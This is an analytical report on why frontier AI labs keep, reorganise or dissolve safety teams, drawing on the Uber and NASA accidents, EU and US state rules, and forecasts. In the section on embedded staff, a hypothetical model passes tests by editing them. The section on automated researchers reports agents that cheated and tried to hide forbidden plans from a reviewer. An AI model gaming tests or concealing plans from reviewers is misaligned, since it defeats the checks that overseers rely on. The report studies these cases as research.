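Frontier labs compete for the same customers, chips and researchers, yet Anthropic has several safety teams and xAI has none. A good explanation of why one lab lacks a safety team must also account for why other labs kept theirs. The table lists seven possible explanations, starting with the best supported.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
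|---|---|---|
| Leaders think the risk is overstated, or that safety can't be separated from engineering | xAI, Mistral | xAI had a small safety team under the same owner |
| The team's founder or head leaves | Superalignment, AGI Readiness | Safety Systems, which outlasted two heads |
| Competition for speed, computing power and staff | Superalignment's missing computing power | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which face the same rivals |
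| Cost-cutting before a share listing | Preparedness, if the *Financial Times* is right | Anthropic, which has also filed for a listing |
| Late entry into the field | Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI | Anthropic, which is younger than OpenAI |
| Open-weight release | DeepSeek | Google and Meta, which release some open models |
| Conflict after a team delays a product | None known | Preparedness, which reportedly ended before the August delay |

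### What leaders believe

An executive who thinks the danger is remote sees little for a safety team to do. One who thinks every engineer should handle safety may worry that a separate team gives the others an excuse to stop caring about it. Either executive can let a team disappear without formally closing it, by not replacing the people who leave.

This explanation has the best evidence because Musk has made the argument in public, and Mistral's leaders have openly played down frontier risk. It can also explain why labs under similar commercial pressure made different choices.

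The main reason to doubt that xAI lost its safety team because of Musk's opinion is that people often find a principle to justify what has already happened. xAI had two or three safety staff under Musk, and he defended having no team only after former employees had complained to journalists. Perhaps the team broke up for other reasons. But that wouldn't explain why xAI, which can afford to hire, still had no meaningful safety team in July 2026. Musk's opinion better explains why xAI didn't rebuild the team than why it lost it.

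### When the head of a team leaves

A lab may drop its safety team after losing the well-known researcher who persuaded the executives to pay for it and recruited its members. The team no longer has its advocate, and some of the people who joined to work with that researcher often leave too. Management then has to find a new head or close the team, and closing it is easier.

A leader's departure is a warning sign for a safety team, but at OpenAI the team survived in four of six cases, not counting the disputed end of Preparedness under Dylan Scandinaro. Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended after their leaders left, while Safety Systems and Preparedness each survived two changes of head.

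The departure may also be a symptom of neglect, as it was at Superalignment if Jan Leike's account is right. Safety Systems carried on after Lilian Weng left, and her departure is easier to interpret because, according to PYMNTS, she left to co-found a startup, Thinking Machines Lab.

### Competition

Suppose a lab's safety tests take four weeks. If it releases a model every six months, the tests take up about 15% of the time between releases. If competition forces it to release every six weeks, the tests take up two thirds. Executives will then look for ways to shorten the tests or run them during training, and they will start to see a separate team that waits for a finished model as an obstacle.

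Competition for computing power puts more direct pressure on safety teams, because chips running alignment experiments can't also be training the next product. OpenAI apparently didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Rival labs also hire each other's researchers. The Next Web reports that at least seven left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, but doesn't say whether any of them worked on safety.

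But faster releases also create more safety work, because a lab that releases more models has more tests to run. In the memo that moved OpenAI's safety teams under research, Mark Chen wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase". Anthropic and Google DeepMind face the same competition and still have dedicated teams. Competition is probably more likely to make labs deprive safety teams of resources or move them than abolish them.

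### Cost-cutting before a listing

A company that is about to sell shares wants to look focused and efficient, so its managers cut projects that bring in no money and merge small teams. OpenAI described its reported changes to Preparedness as streamlining before its listing. Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests", and the company closed its video app, Sora, according to The Next Web.

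Simpler reporting lines are a more likely motive for the change than saving money. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and one safety team's salaries are a tiny expense for a company with annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. Anthropic has also filed for a listing and has kept its safety teams.

NASA's history is better evidence that years of budget cuts can weaken a safety organisation. NASA cut the space shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a shuttle and its crew that year, found that NASA had eliminated safety posts and that careers in safety had lost prestige. But NASA was shrinking, while the leading AI companies are growing quickly. Budget cuts would become a much more plausible explanation if investment in AI collapsed.

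### Late entry, open weights and conflict

A young lab can use safety methods that older labs have published. In March 2026, for example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that retrains a model to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias, with little human help. Its code is public, so a new lab could run it instead of hiring researchers. This explanation is plausible, but no lab is known to have given it as a reason for not having a team, and Mistral's poor results on safety benchmarks give little reason to think it has copied the best methods available. A young lab can also have its own safety team. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made safety research part of the new company from the start.

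A lab that released only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need fewer safeguards staff. It couldn't filter requests to a copy on somebody else's computer or ban the person using it. But Google and Meta have released open models (Gemma and Llama), and both have safety teams. Most developers of open models also run their own chat services, which still need filters. And since they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, they have more reason to test it thoroughly first.

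The last explanation is that a safety team delays a launch, the company loses customers to a rival, and the executives who missed their targets then reduce the team's power. The end of OpenAI's Preparedness team does not seem to fit this explanation, because it reportedly came before OpenAI slowed work on Astra. Devin Kim's claim that xAI fired him for complaining about safety is a closer match, but it concerns one engineer rather than a team, and he still has to prove it.

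Conflict is listed last because no known case supports it, but it may matter more than its position suggests. Outsiders rarely learn who asked for a delay, and a company that punished a safety team would have a strong reason to describe the punishment as a routine reorganisation.

### The case for embedded safety staff

Most of these pressures give labs a reason to move safety staff rather than dismiss them, so it matters whether those staff work better inside or outside the groups that build the models.

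Suppose a lab spends three months training a model to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. In the second week, the model starts passing by editing the tests. A safety researcher in the training group can notice this in the logs that afternoon and change the reward. A central team that receives the finished model ten weeks later will find a habit that training has reinforced thousands of times. The team can then recommend retraining, which is expensive, or a filter that catches some of the bad behavior but doesn't fix the cause.

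The embedded researcher also knows what has changed since the last model and can guess where the new problems will be. Central teams depend on other people to tell them about these changes, which worried some of the staff Google moved to global affairs. Engineers may listen more readily to a colleague who helped them fix a bug than to a department that sends them reports. The Next Web notes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Other staff may also decide that safety is the central team's responsibility and not theirs.

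These arguments are strong and would apply even at a lab whose managers cared only about safety. Critics of embedding worry about labs whose managers also care about deadlines.

In the example, the researcher who notices the problem in week two will probably get it fixed, because the fix takes the manager only a day. If the same researcher finds something serious in the last week, fixing it may mean missing the launch. The manager decides whether to pass the warning on, and may also decide the researcher's next promotion. Embedded staff are therefore most effective on problems that are quick to fix and least effective when a lab has to choose between safety and its schedule, which is when it most needs someone to object.

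Embedding also scatters the evidence of safety work across other teams, as in the earlier example of the forty people who changed desks, and makes responsibility harder to trace. If a named team judges that a dangerous model is safe to release, regulators and journalists know whom to ask later.

Nobody has systematically compared the two arrangements at AI labs. But official investigators have described in unusual detail how safety staff were organised before two fatal accidents.

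### Uber had no safety division

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents for the US government, found that Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible for both running the tests and assessing their risks.

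Some of the unit's decisions look reasonable separately but were dangerous together:

- The software did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its mind about what she was, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.
- When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason.
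- Uber's system switched off the car's own automatic brakes during tests, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the accident. Its brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of them.
- In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

All of this left the safety of the test to one person, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so.

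The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

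Uber's experience casts some doubt on the view that safety can be everyone's job. Its test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The operators therefore knew about a danger that the software didn't account for, but nobody was responsible for checking the software against what they knew. Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once operators worked alone, no colleague was in the car to notice violations.

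After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager. It moved the operational safety and training teams from the operations department to the new one, and made them independent of the people who developed and tested the software. It also put a second person back in each car, rewrote the software and solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its radar. In a simulation of the accident, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

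Uber made all these changes at about the same time and also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, so nobody can say how much the new department contributed. Investigators also look closely at a company only after something has gone wrong. Other self-driving units may have had no safety department and no deaths. The case shows how a company can miss dangers when safety is an extra duty for the head of operations, but not how often that happens.

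### NASA had safety offices without independence

NASA had safety staff when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers were worried, but managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how NASA reformed its safety organisation after two earlier disasters. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered the agency to create separate safety offices, but their money still came from the programmes they were meant to oversee. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office at its headquarters but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors found that safety offices elsewhere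 in NASA still got most of their funds from the activities they were checking, and this had not changed by 2003.

NASA had a safety office for most of those 36 years, so checking only whether one existed would have missed the problem. The offices were weak because of who paid for them and what they had the power to stop.

NASA also had trouble combining information from its different offices. Sometimes the shuttle office handled foam loss, sometimes the fuel tank office did, and sometimes nobody formally recorded it as a problem with the flight. The shuttle office usually sent nobody to the meetings meant to bring this information together. During Columbia's last flight, engineers with the right expertise studied the damage but had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The board considered this limited contact the most important reason the two groups communicated so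 badly.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. One of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

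Supporters of embedding can also cite the investigation. The board criticised NASA for separating its system safety engineers from mainstream engineering, which left them too weak to influence the shuttle's design. It admired the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years and more without a reactor accident. In that programme, the engineers who set the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that only monitors them.

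But the Navy's engineers don't answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The board wanted people who knew the machine well and had their own budget and the power to refuse. Embedded safety staff have the knowledge but not that power, and a remote central team that only advises has neither. At an AI lab, the closest equivalent would be the mixed arrangement described earlier, in which a central group must approve each launch.

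There is some evidence that independent checks work. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies rockets for the US Air Force, has no stake in the launch schedule. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches Aerospace verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The figures don't isolate the effect of the checks, so part of the gap may come from better-tested rockets or bigger budgets.

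### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

A technical authority needs requirements to enforce. Engineers know roughly how much heat a reactor can take, but nobody knows how to measure whether a model will behave well in every situation it meets. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An independent team with the power to stop a release would have had no test result to justify stopping it.

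NASA's headquarters could also pay for an independent authority without losing customers to a competitor. At an AI lab, the same revenue funds the safety team and the product teams, and delaying a release may reduce it. The board could give the safety team its own budget, but it still answers to shareholders.

Another difference favors embedding. Shuttle safety staff mainly checked other people's work, while alignment researchers have to invent the methods that make a model safe. They need access to the model's training and lose a lot if they work at a distance from it. The accidents are much better evidence about who should test a finished model and approve its release than about which team alignment researchers should belong to.

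The case for an independent check is in some ways stronger for AI models than for test cars, because a mistaken approval can be harder to reverse. Uber stopped its road tests in every city the day after the crash in Tempe. A lab can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve one whose weights people have downloaded.

### Could AI systems replace safety researchers?

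AI systems can now do some alignment research, which gives managers a new reason to employ fewer people for it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner did through an Anthropic fellowship program.

The researchers chose ten common failures, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked a small open-weight model that had it. Five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to fix the model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, and each could see what the other four had tried.

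The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result a method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which stopped the agents from doing well by fixing only the easiest benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 20% on the other would get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, less than the ordinary average of 0.5. If it made no progress on one benchmark, it would get zero.

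Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, they paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, in up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips they used for training, and one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

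The comparison favors the agents, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct one. The humans submitted an idea and never learned its score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. With a few rounds of feedback, the humans would probably have done much better. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Even so, a lab deciding whom to employ would care about the results it gets for a given price, and by that standard the agents did very well.

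The fixes also had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could detect only large losses. All ten repaired models scored lower than before on a benchmark for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. A lab would want to know whether those losses were real before using the methods in a product.

A smaller experiment was closer to a lab's actual work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested AI agents on a different problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's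 supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers on that problem too.

In the August study, people still had to choose the failures, check the benchmarks by hand, design the rules and guard against cheating. Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, the monitoring system and a later review identified 39 as cheating. In most of these, an agent had retrained the same model hoping for a better score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so a lab that relied on more capable ones would need better checks.

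The bigger limit is that the agents need something to measure. They can improve a model's score for deception because people have already worked out what deception looks like and built a test for it. They had no score to improve for a failure that nobody had noticed, such as the one Anthropic's own audits missed. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose and build the benchmarks, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine those methods.

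This division of labor could shrink a team considerably. Suppose 15 of a lab's 40 alignment researchers spend their time looking for training methods that fix known failures. If agents can do that work, the lab could dismiss the 15 or ask them to look for unknown failures. More projects also become worth doing when each takes less work, so a lab that takes safety seriously might keep everyone and get much more done. The decision would probably depend on what the lab's leaders already thought of the team.

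Five people with their own head and a thousand AI agents would still count as a dedicated safety team, even though the team would look tiny by headcount. The greater risk to the team's existence is that fixing alignment failures becomes a routine step in training that the training group can run by itself. That group's managers could then argue, with more justification than Musk had in early 2026, that safety is part of engineering. No lab is known to have closed a safety team for this reason.

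The agents in these studies also did only one kind of safety work. They did not decide whether a model was too dangerous to release or tell an executive to delay a launch. Automation could therefore replace many of the researchers who improve a lab's models, but not the smaller number of people whose job is to object to those models.

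## What pushes a lab to keep a safety team?

The main rules for frontier AI in Europe and the United States require labs to document how they handle severe risks, but none requires a dedicated safety team. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because companies that sign it also promise enough staff, money and computing power to manage those risks, and qualified people to test their models.

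| | Safety team | Named responsible person | Adequate resources | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Qualified testing teams, which need not be permanent | An executive who monitors risk, on the code's standard route | Yes | A framework for the regulator, with a public summary where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | A public framework that the lab must follow |
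| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Three contacts for official questions | No | As in California, but in detail |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from 2028 | None reported | Contacts for the regulator | None reported | As in California, plus a yearly audit |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose models pose "systemic risks", such as helping people build weapons or escaping human control. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

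The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides responsibility for these risks into four jobs: managing them, monitoring how they are managed, checking the whole system and overseeing it. Companies have some freedom in assigning the jobs, but those that follow a standard arrangement are presumed to comply. In that arrangement, the heads of research and product manage the risks that their own work creates. Another executive monitors them and is responsible for the risk assessments, a head of audit or someone similar checks the system, and a board committee oversees it. This is close to the model that Schuett adapted from finance.

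The executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. Uber's head of operations, who both ran the road tests and assessed their dangers, would not have met this condition. Mia Glaese, who has been in charge of both research and safety at OpenAI since July 2026, would not meet it either. Jared Kaplan, who is both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, probably wouldn't. Either company may have assigned the monitoring to another executive or satisfied the regulator in some other way. Google's transfer of 90 risk staff to its global affairs division fits the condition better, though it took them further from Gemini's developers.

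The code also requires a company's leaders to ensure that the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team could have cited such a rule when the company failed to deliver the computing power it had promised. But the code sets no minimum and requires only that resources be appropriate to the risk, so a lab and a regulator could disagree about whether five people are enough.

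The most specific staffing rules are in an appendix on testing. Testers must combine technical skill with knowledge relevant to the danger, such as biology. A doctorate, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used test would count in their favor. The company must give them computing power, "adequate staffing", access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and time. For most risks, the code suggests at least 20 business days. A lab that signs therefore can't easily cut its testing to a few days, but it could still move four qualified engineers from a product to testing for a month and then move them back, rather than keep a dedicated team.

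The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but none of the Chinese developers discussed earlier. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, as it had announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

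These signatures are a poor guide to staffing. Meta did not sign but has a named safety team, while xAI signed, soon broke its own safety policy, and had no meaningful safety team a year later. The code does give a reason to be more careful about Mistral, which may have a framework that the public has never seen. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where it is needed to deal with the risks.

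The AI Office may be slow to notice that a lab's testing team has shrunk, because it has staffing problems of its own. In their 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting said its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). One subject is "internal governance practices", which are the lab's ways of making sure it carries out the rest. Having a single employee work through a checklist could count as such a practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy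 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill the governor had vetoed.

But the lab must then follow its own framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that a safety team will review every model, a lab that dissolves the team and releases its next model without a review breaks the law. It can avoid this by rewriting the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a lab can still dissolve a team named in its framework, but not quite as quietly as it could dissolve other teams. A cautious lawyer might advise the lab not to mention a team at all, and Anthropic and OpenAI already name few of the groups that do the work.

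The penalty is also small compared with the cost of a team. The study by Chen and colleagues uses a rate of $150 an hour for a safety researcher, so 40 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $12 million. For a lab that cared only about money, keeping the team would be cheaper only if the lab expected at least a dozen maximum penalties a year without it.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Each large developer must also give the state three contacts, the first of whom answers official questions. The act doesn't require any of them to know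 about AI safety, so a lab could name three lawyers. The act also creates an office that can write further rules, so the requirements could grow.

Illinois will add an outside check from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the law and to assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer except a fee that doesn't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a duty to have a safety team, but an auditor who examines a control has to ask who operates it. If one engineer operates it alongside two other jobs, the auditor may report that. The law also has rules on publishing the report, according to Davis Wright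 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove even these modest pressures. The most prominent federal measure of 2026 was a set of voluntary promises.

### Promises to officials

The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and noted that nobody can enforce the accord in court. xAI had no known dedicated safety team when it signed, and it could appoint an auditor and a board committee without forming a safety team.

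OpenAI had already accepted firmer conditions in October 2025, when it needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would be able to block a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This committee consists of directors and is separate from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

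The committee of OpenAI directors can stop a release, which most safety teams can't do. But directors can't test a model themselves, and they will stop a release only if somebody tells them what is wrong with it. If OpenAI's safety staff lost their independence, the committee would keep all its powers but would be less likely to hear about problems that justify using them.

### Can outside evaluators replace a team?

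In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and in November the company named METR and three other organisations. A manager trying to save money might then ask why the lab should also pay its own testers.

The manager's argument is reasonable for dangerous-capability evaluations. METR's staff don't depend on the lab for their careers, and the public is more likely to believe their results. A lab could keep one or two people to deal with the evaluators and move the rest of its testers to other work.

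A lab that relied on outside evaluators instead of its own safety team would soon run into difficulties. Evaluators need someone inside the lab who can give them the right version of the model, explain how it was trained and tell them when a surprising result is probably a fault in the test. Tomek Korbak did much of this for METR at OpenAI before the company dismissed him. Evaluators can describe a real problem when they find one, but the lab's own staff have to retrain the model. Staff also have to keep blocking new jailbreaks and banning accounts in the months after an outside assessment ends.

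The European code requires signatories to use independent evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations", unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or they search properly and find nobody qualified. If the search fails, a signatory that had dismissed its own testers would have nobody to evaluate the model.

Outside evaluators are therefore more likely to need a safety team than to replace one, and they may strengthen its position. A head of safety whose requests for more computing power have failed can cite an outside report that found the same shortage. Under the code, the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, within the limits of confidentiality.

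### One compliance officer and no safety team

A hypothetical lab has 1,500 employees, $2 billion in annual revenue and a model well above California's threshold, but nobody there works mainly on safety. Its compliance officer, a lawyer who reports to the chief executive, wrote its framework with the help of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that already has sections on responsibilities and resources. In the framework, the lab promises that product engineers will test each new model for dangerous abilities and that the compliance officer will review the results. Before each release, four engineers spend a week running public benchmarks, and she reads their summary.

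The lab complies with California's law. It has published a framework and follows it. The law also requires an anonymous complaints channel and summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from the lab's own use of its models. The compliance officer can organise both. In New York, she registers herself and two colleagues as the contacts, and expands the framework if the state finds it not detailed enough. In Illinois, the lab hires an auditor in 2028. The auditor may write that the lab's controls are weak but can't fault it for lacking a team it never promised. If the lab joins the White House accord, it also needs a board committee and an auditor.

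If the lab has signed the European code, it will struggle to show that it complies. Its engineers can run a benchmark but aren't qualified to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. One week of testing is far short of the suggested 20 business days, and public benchmarks alone are unlikely to reveal everything the model can do. The lab also hasn't looked for outside evaluators. Its compliance officer may be independent enough, since she doesn't run research or products, but the standard route also calls for her to be a member of the executive management.

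The lab can fix all of this without creating a safety team. It could hire a biologist and a security specialist into its product groups, give them a month before each release, bring in an outside evaluator and promote the compliance officer. These changes would give it two embedded safety staff and a much stronger case with the regulator. If it refused to sign the code, as Meta did, it would have to show by other means that it met the AI Act's requirements.

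In California, whether a lab can legally release a model without a safety team could depend on one sentence in its framework. If its compliance officer had copied another lab's line that "our safety team approves every release", the lab would break the law by releasing its next model without that team's approval.

### Researchers and customers

The rules would let this lab keep operating without a safety team, so pressure to form one would have to come from the people it depends on.

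Researchers who care about safety can choose where to work. When Jan Leike chose Anthropic, the company gave him a new team to work on almost the same problems as Superalignment. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a company's safety record might become an important factor in hiring. She added that engineers outside safety might also avoid a company they considered reckless, for fear of sharing the blame.

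The effect on OpenAI was weaker, since it did not rebuild Superalignment to win back the people it had lost. Recruitment probably puts the most pressure on labs that already want these researchers and very little on a lab whose owner thinks safety teams are fake, so it may widen the gap between labs. High pay also weakens this pressure. Lazzaro mentions reported packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. Some safety researchers leave the labs altogether, and the experts behind the European code note that Britain's AI Security Institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

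There is no publicly known case of a business customer or an insurer making a lab create, keep or enlarge a safety team. Customers have influence, but a bank that buys access to a model worries mainly about leaked data, outages and wrong answers. Those worries give a lab reason to hire security and reliability engineers, but only a few of them would lead it to study whether its next model might deceive its developers. Insurers would need a way to identify careless labs before they could charge them more. The Illinois audits might eventually provide one.

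### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees have tried to influence how labs organise safety work, with little success. Neither Google nor xAI gave way to the complaints described earlier, and no letter, leak or lawsuit is known to have saved or restored a safety team.

California's SB 53 now forbids a developer to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger created by the company or a violation of the act. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's act has no such protection. SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel with the same monthly updates as the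 one in Illinois, which the firm presents as an advance on California.

This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. This part of the act would probably not help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR, but it might if the real reason was his internal warnings, as he believes.

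The act could also protect hundreds of people at a lab that makes safety everyone's job instead of having a safety team, even if the lab did so to avoid creating a powerful department. If every engineer is responsible for managing the risks, a lawyer could argue that every engineer has these protections, including the right to report the company.

### Public incidents

Incidents put the most visible pressure on labs, but labs usually respond by changing their products and controls. xAI changed Grok after the scandal over sexual images, and OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, but neither is known to have formed a safety team in response. Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work within weeks of security incidents involving its own models, possibly in response to them.

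The clearest case of an accident that produced a safety department comes from outside the frontier labs, at Uber.

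## What did forecasters ask, and what did they predict?

Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* collects users' forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2036. By early June 2026, the 2026 part had resolved Yes, and the community prediction, which combines those forecasts, stood at 28% for 2030 and 20% for 2036.

If a leading lab already has no safety team, it seems strange to predict that every leading lab will probably have one in 2030. Whether the forecasts make sense depends on which companies count as leading labs, what counts as a team, and whether the question covers a single day or a longer period.

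### Arb's list

The question comes from *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Arb Research, a research consultancy, compiled in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned the list to get better models of how AI would develop. The list covers topics from the price of computing power to the chance that an AI will persuade someone to commit a crime.

Arb's researchers wrote the question "will there be at least one leading lab without an internal safety team?" for 2026, 2030, 2034 and 2045. They gave it three stars, their highest rating for importance, and marked it as suitable for a forecasting tournament.

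They also wrote two questions that would have been more informative. One, which got two stars, was how many leading labs would have no safety team. The other was what fraction of researchers at leading labs would work on safety rather than capabilities, an idea they took from the 2023 survey of 51 specialists described earlier. It got three stars, but the researchers marked it as possibly unresolvable, and they were probably right, since outside estimates of a lab's safety staff can differ by a factor of three. Whether a team exists looks easier to establish than how big it is, although the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team suggests that this isn't always true.

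Arb proposed a "resolution council", a group of people who would investigate questions with no obvious source for the answer and give their judgement. Arb did not include the council in the safety-team question, so the forecasting site had to interpret the terms. Arb also thought more of its questions would suit Manifold, a site with looser rules, than Metaculus, where questions are meant to be explicit and rigorous.

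Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024), a series of 20 questions that began on 31 January 2024, is based mostly on Arb's list. Metaculus credits Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin with the research. For the safety-team question, Metaculus kept 2026 and 2030, replaced 2034 with 2036 and dropped 2045. It also changed the wording from "by" each year to "in" each year, which makes a large difference to the forecasts.

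### Which labs are "leading"?

Arb defined a leading lab by the size of its training runs. In the last two years, the lab must have done a run that satisfied this condition at the time:

lab's training run ≥ largest training run ever ÷ 100

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Arb's threshold for a leading lab would be 5 × 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, or four times that threshold. A company that repeated the GPT-4 run today would therefore count as a leading lab, although its model would be more than three years behind. The main duties in California's SB 53 start at 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the threshold, so a lab can be "leading" in Arb's sense even if its training runs are far too small for those duties to apply.

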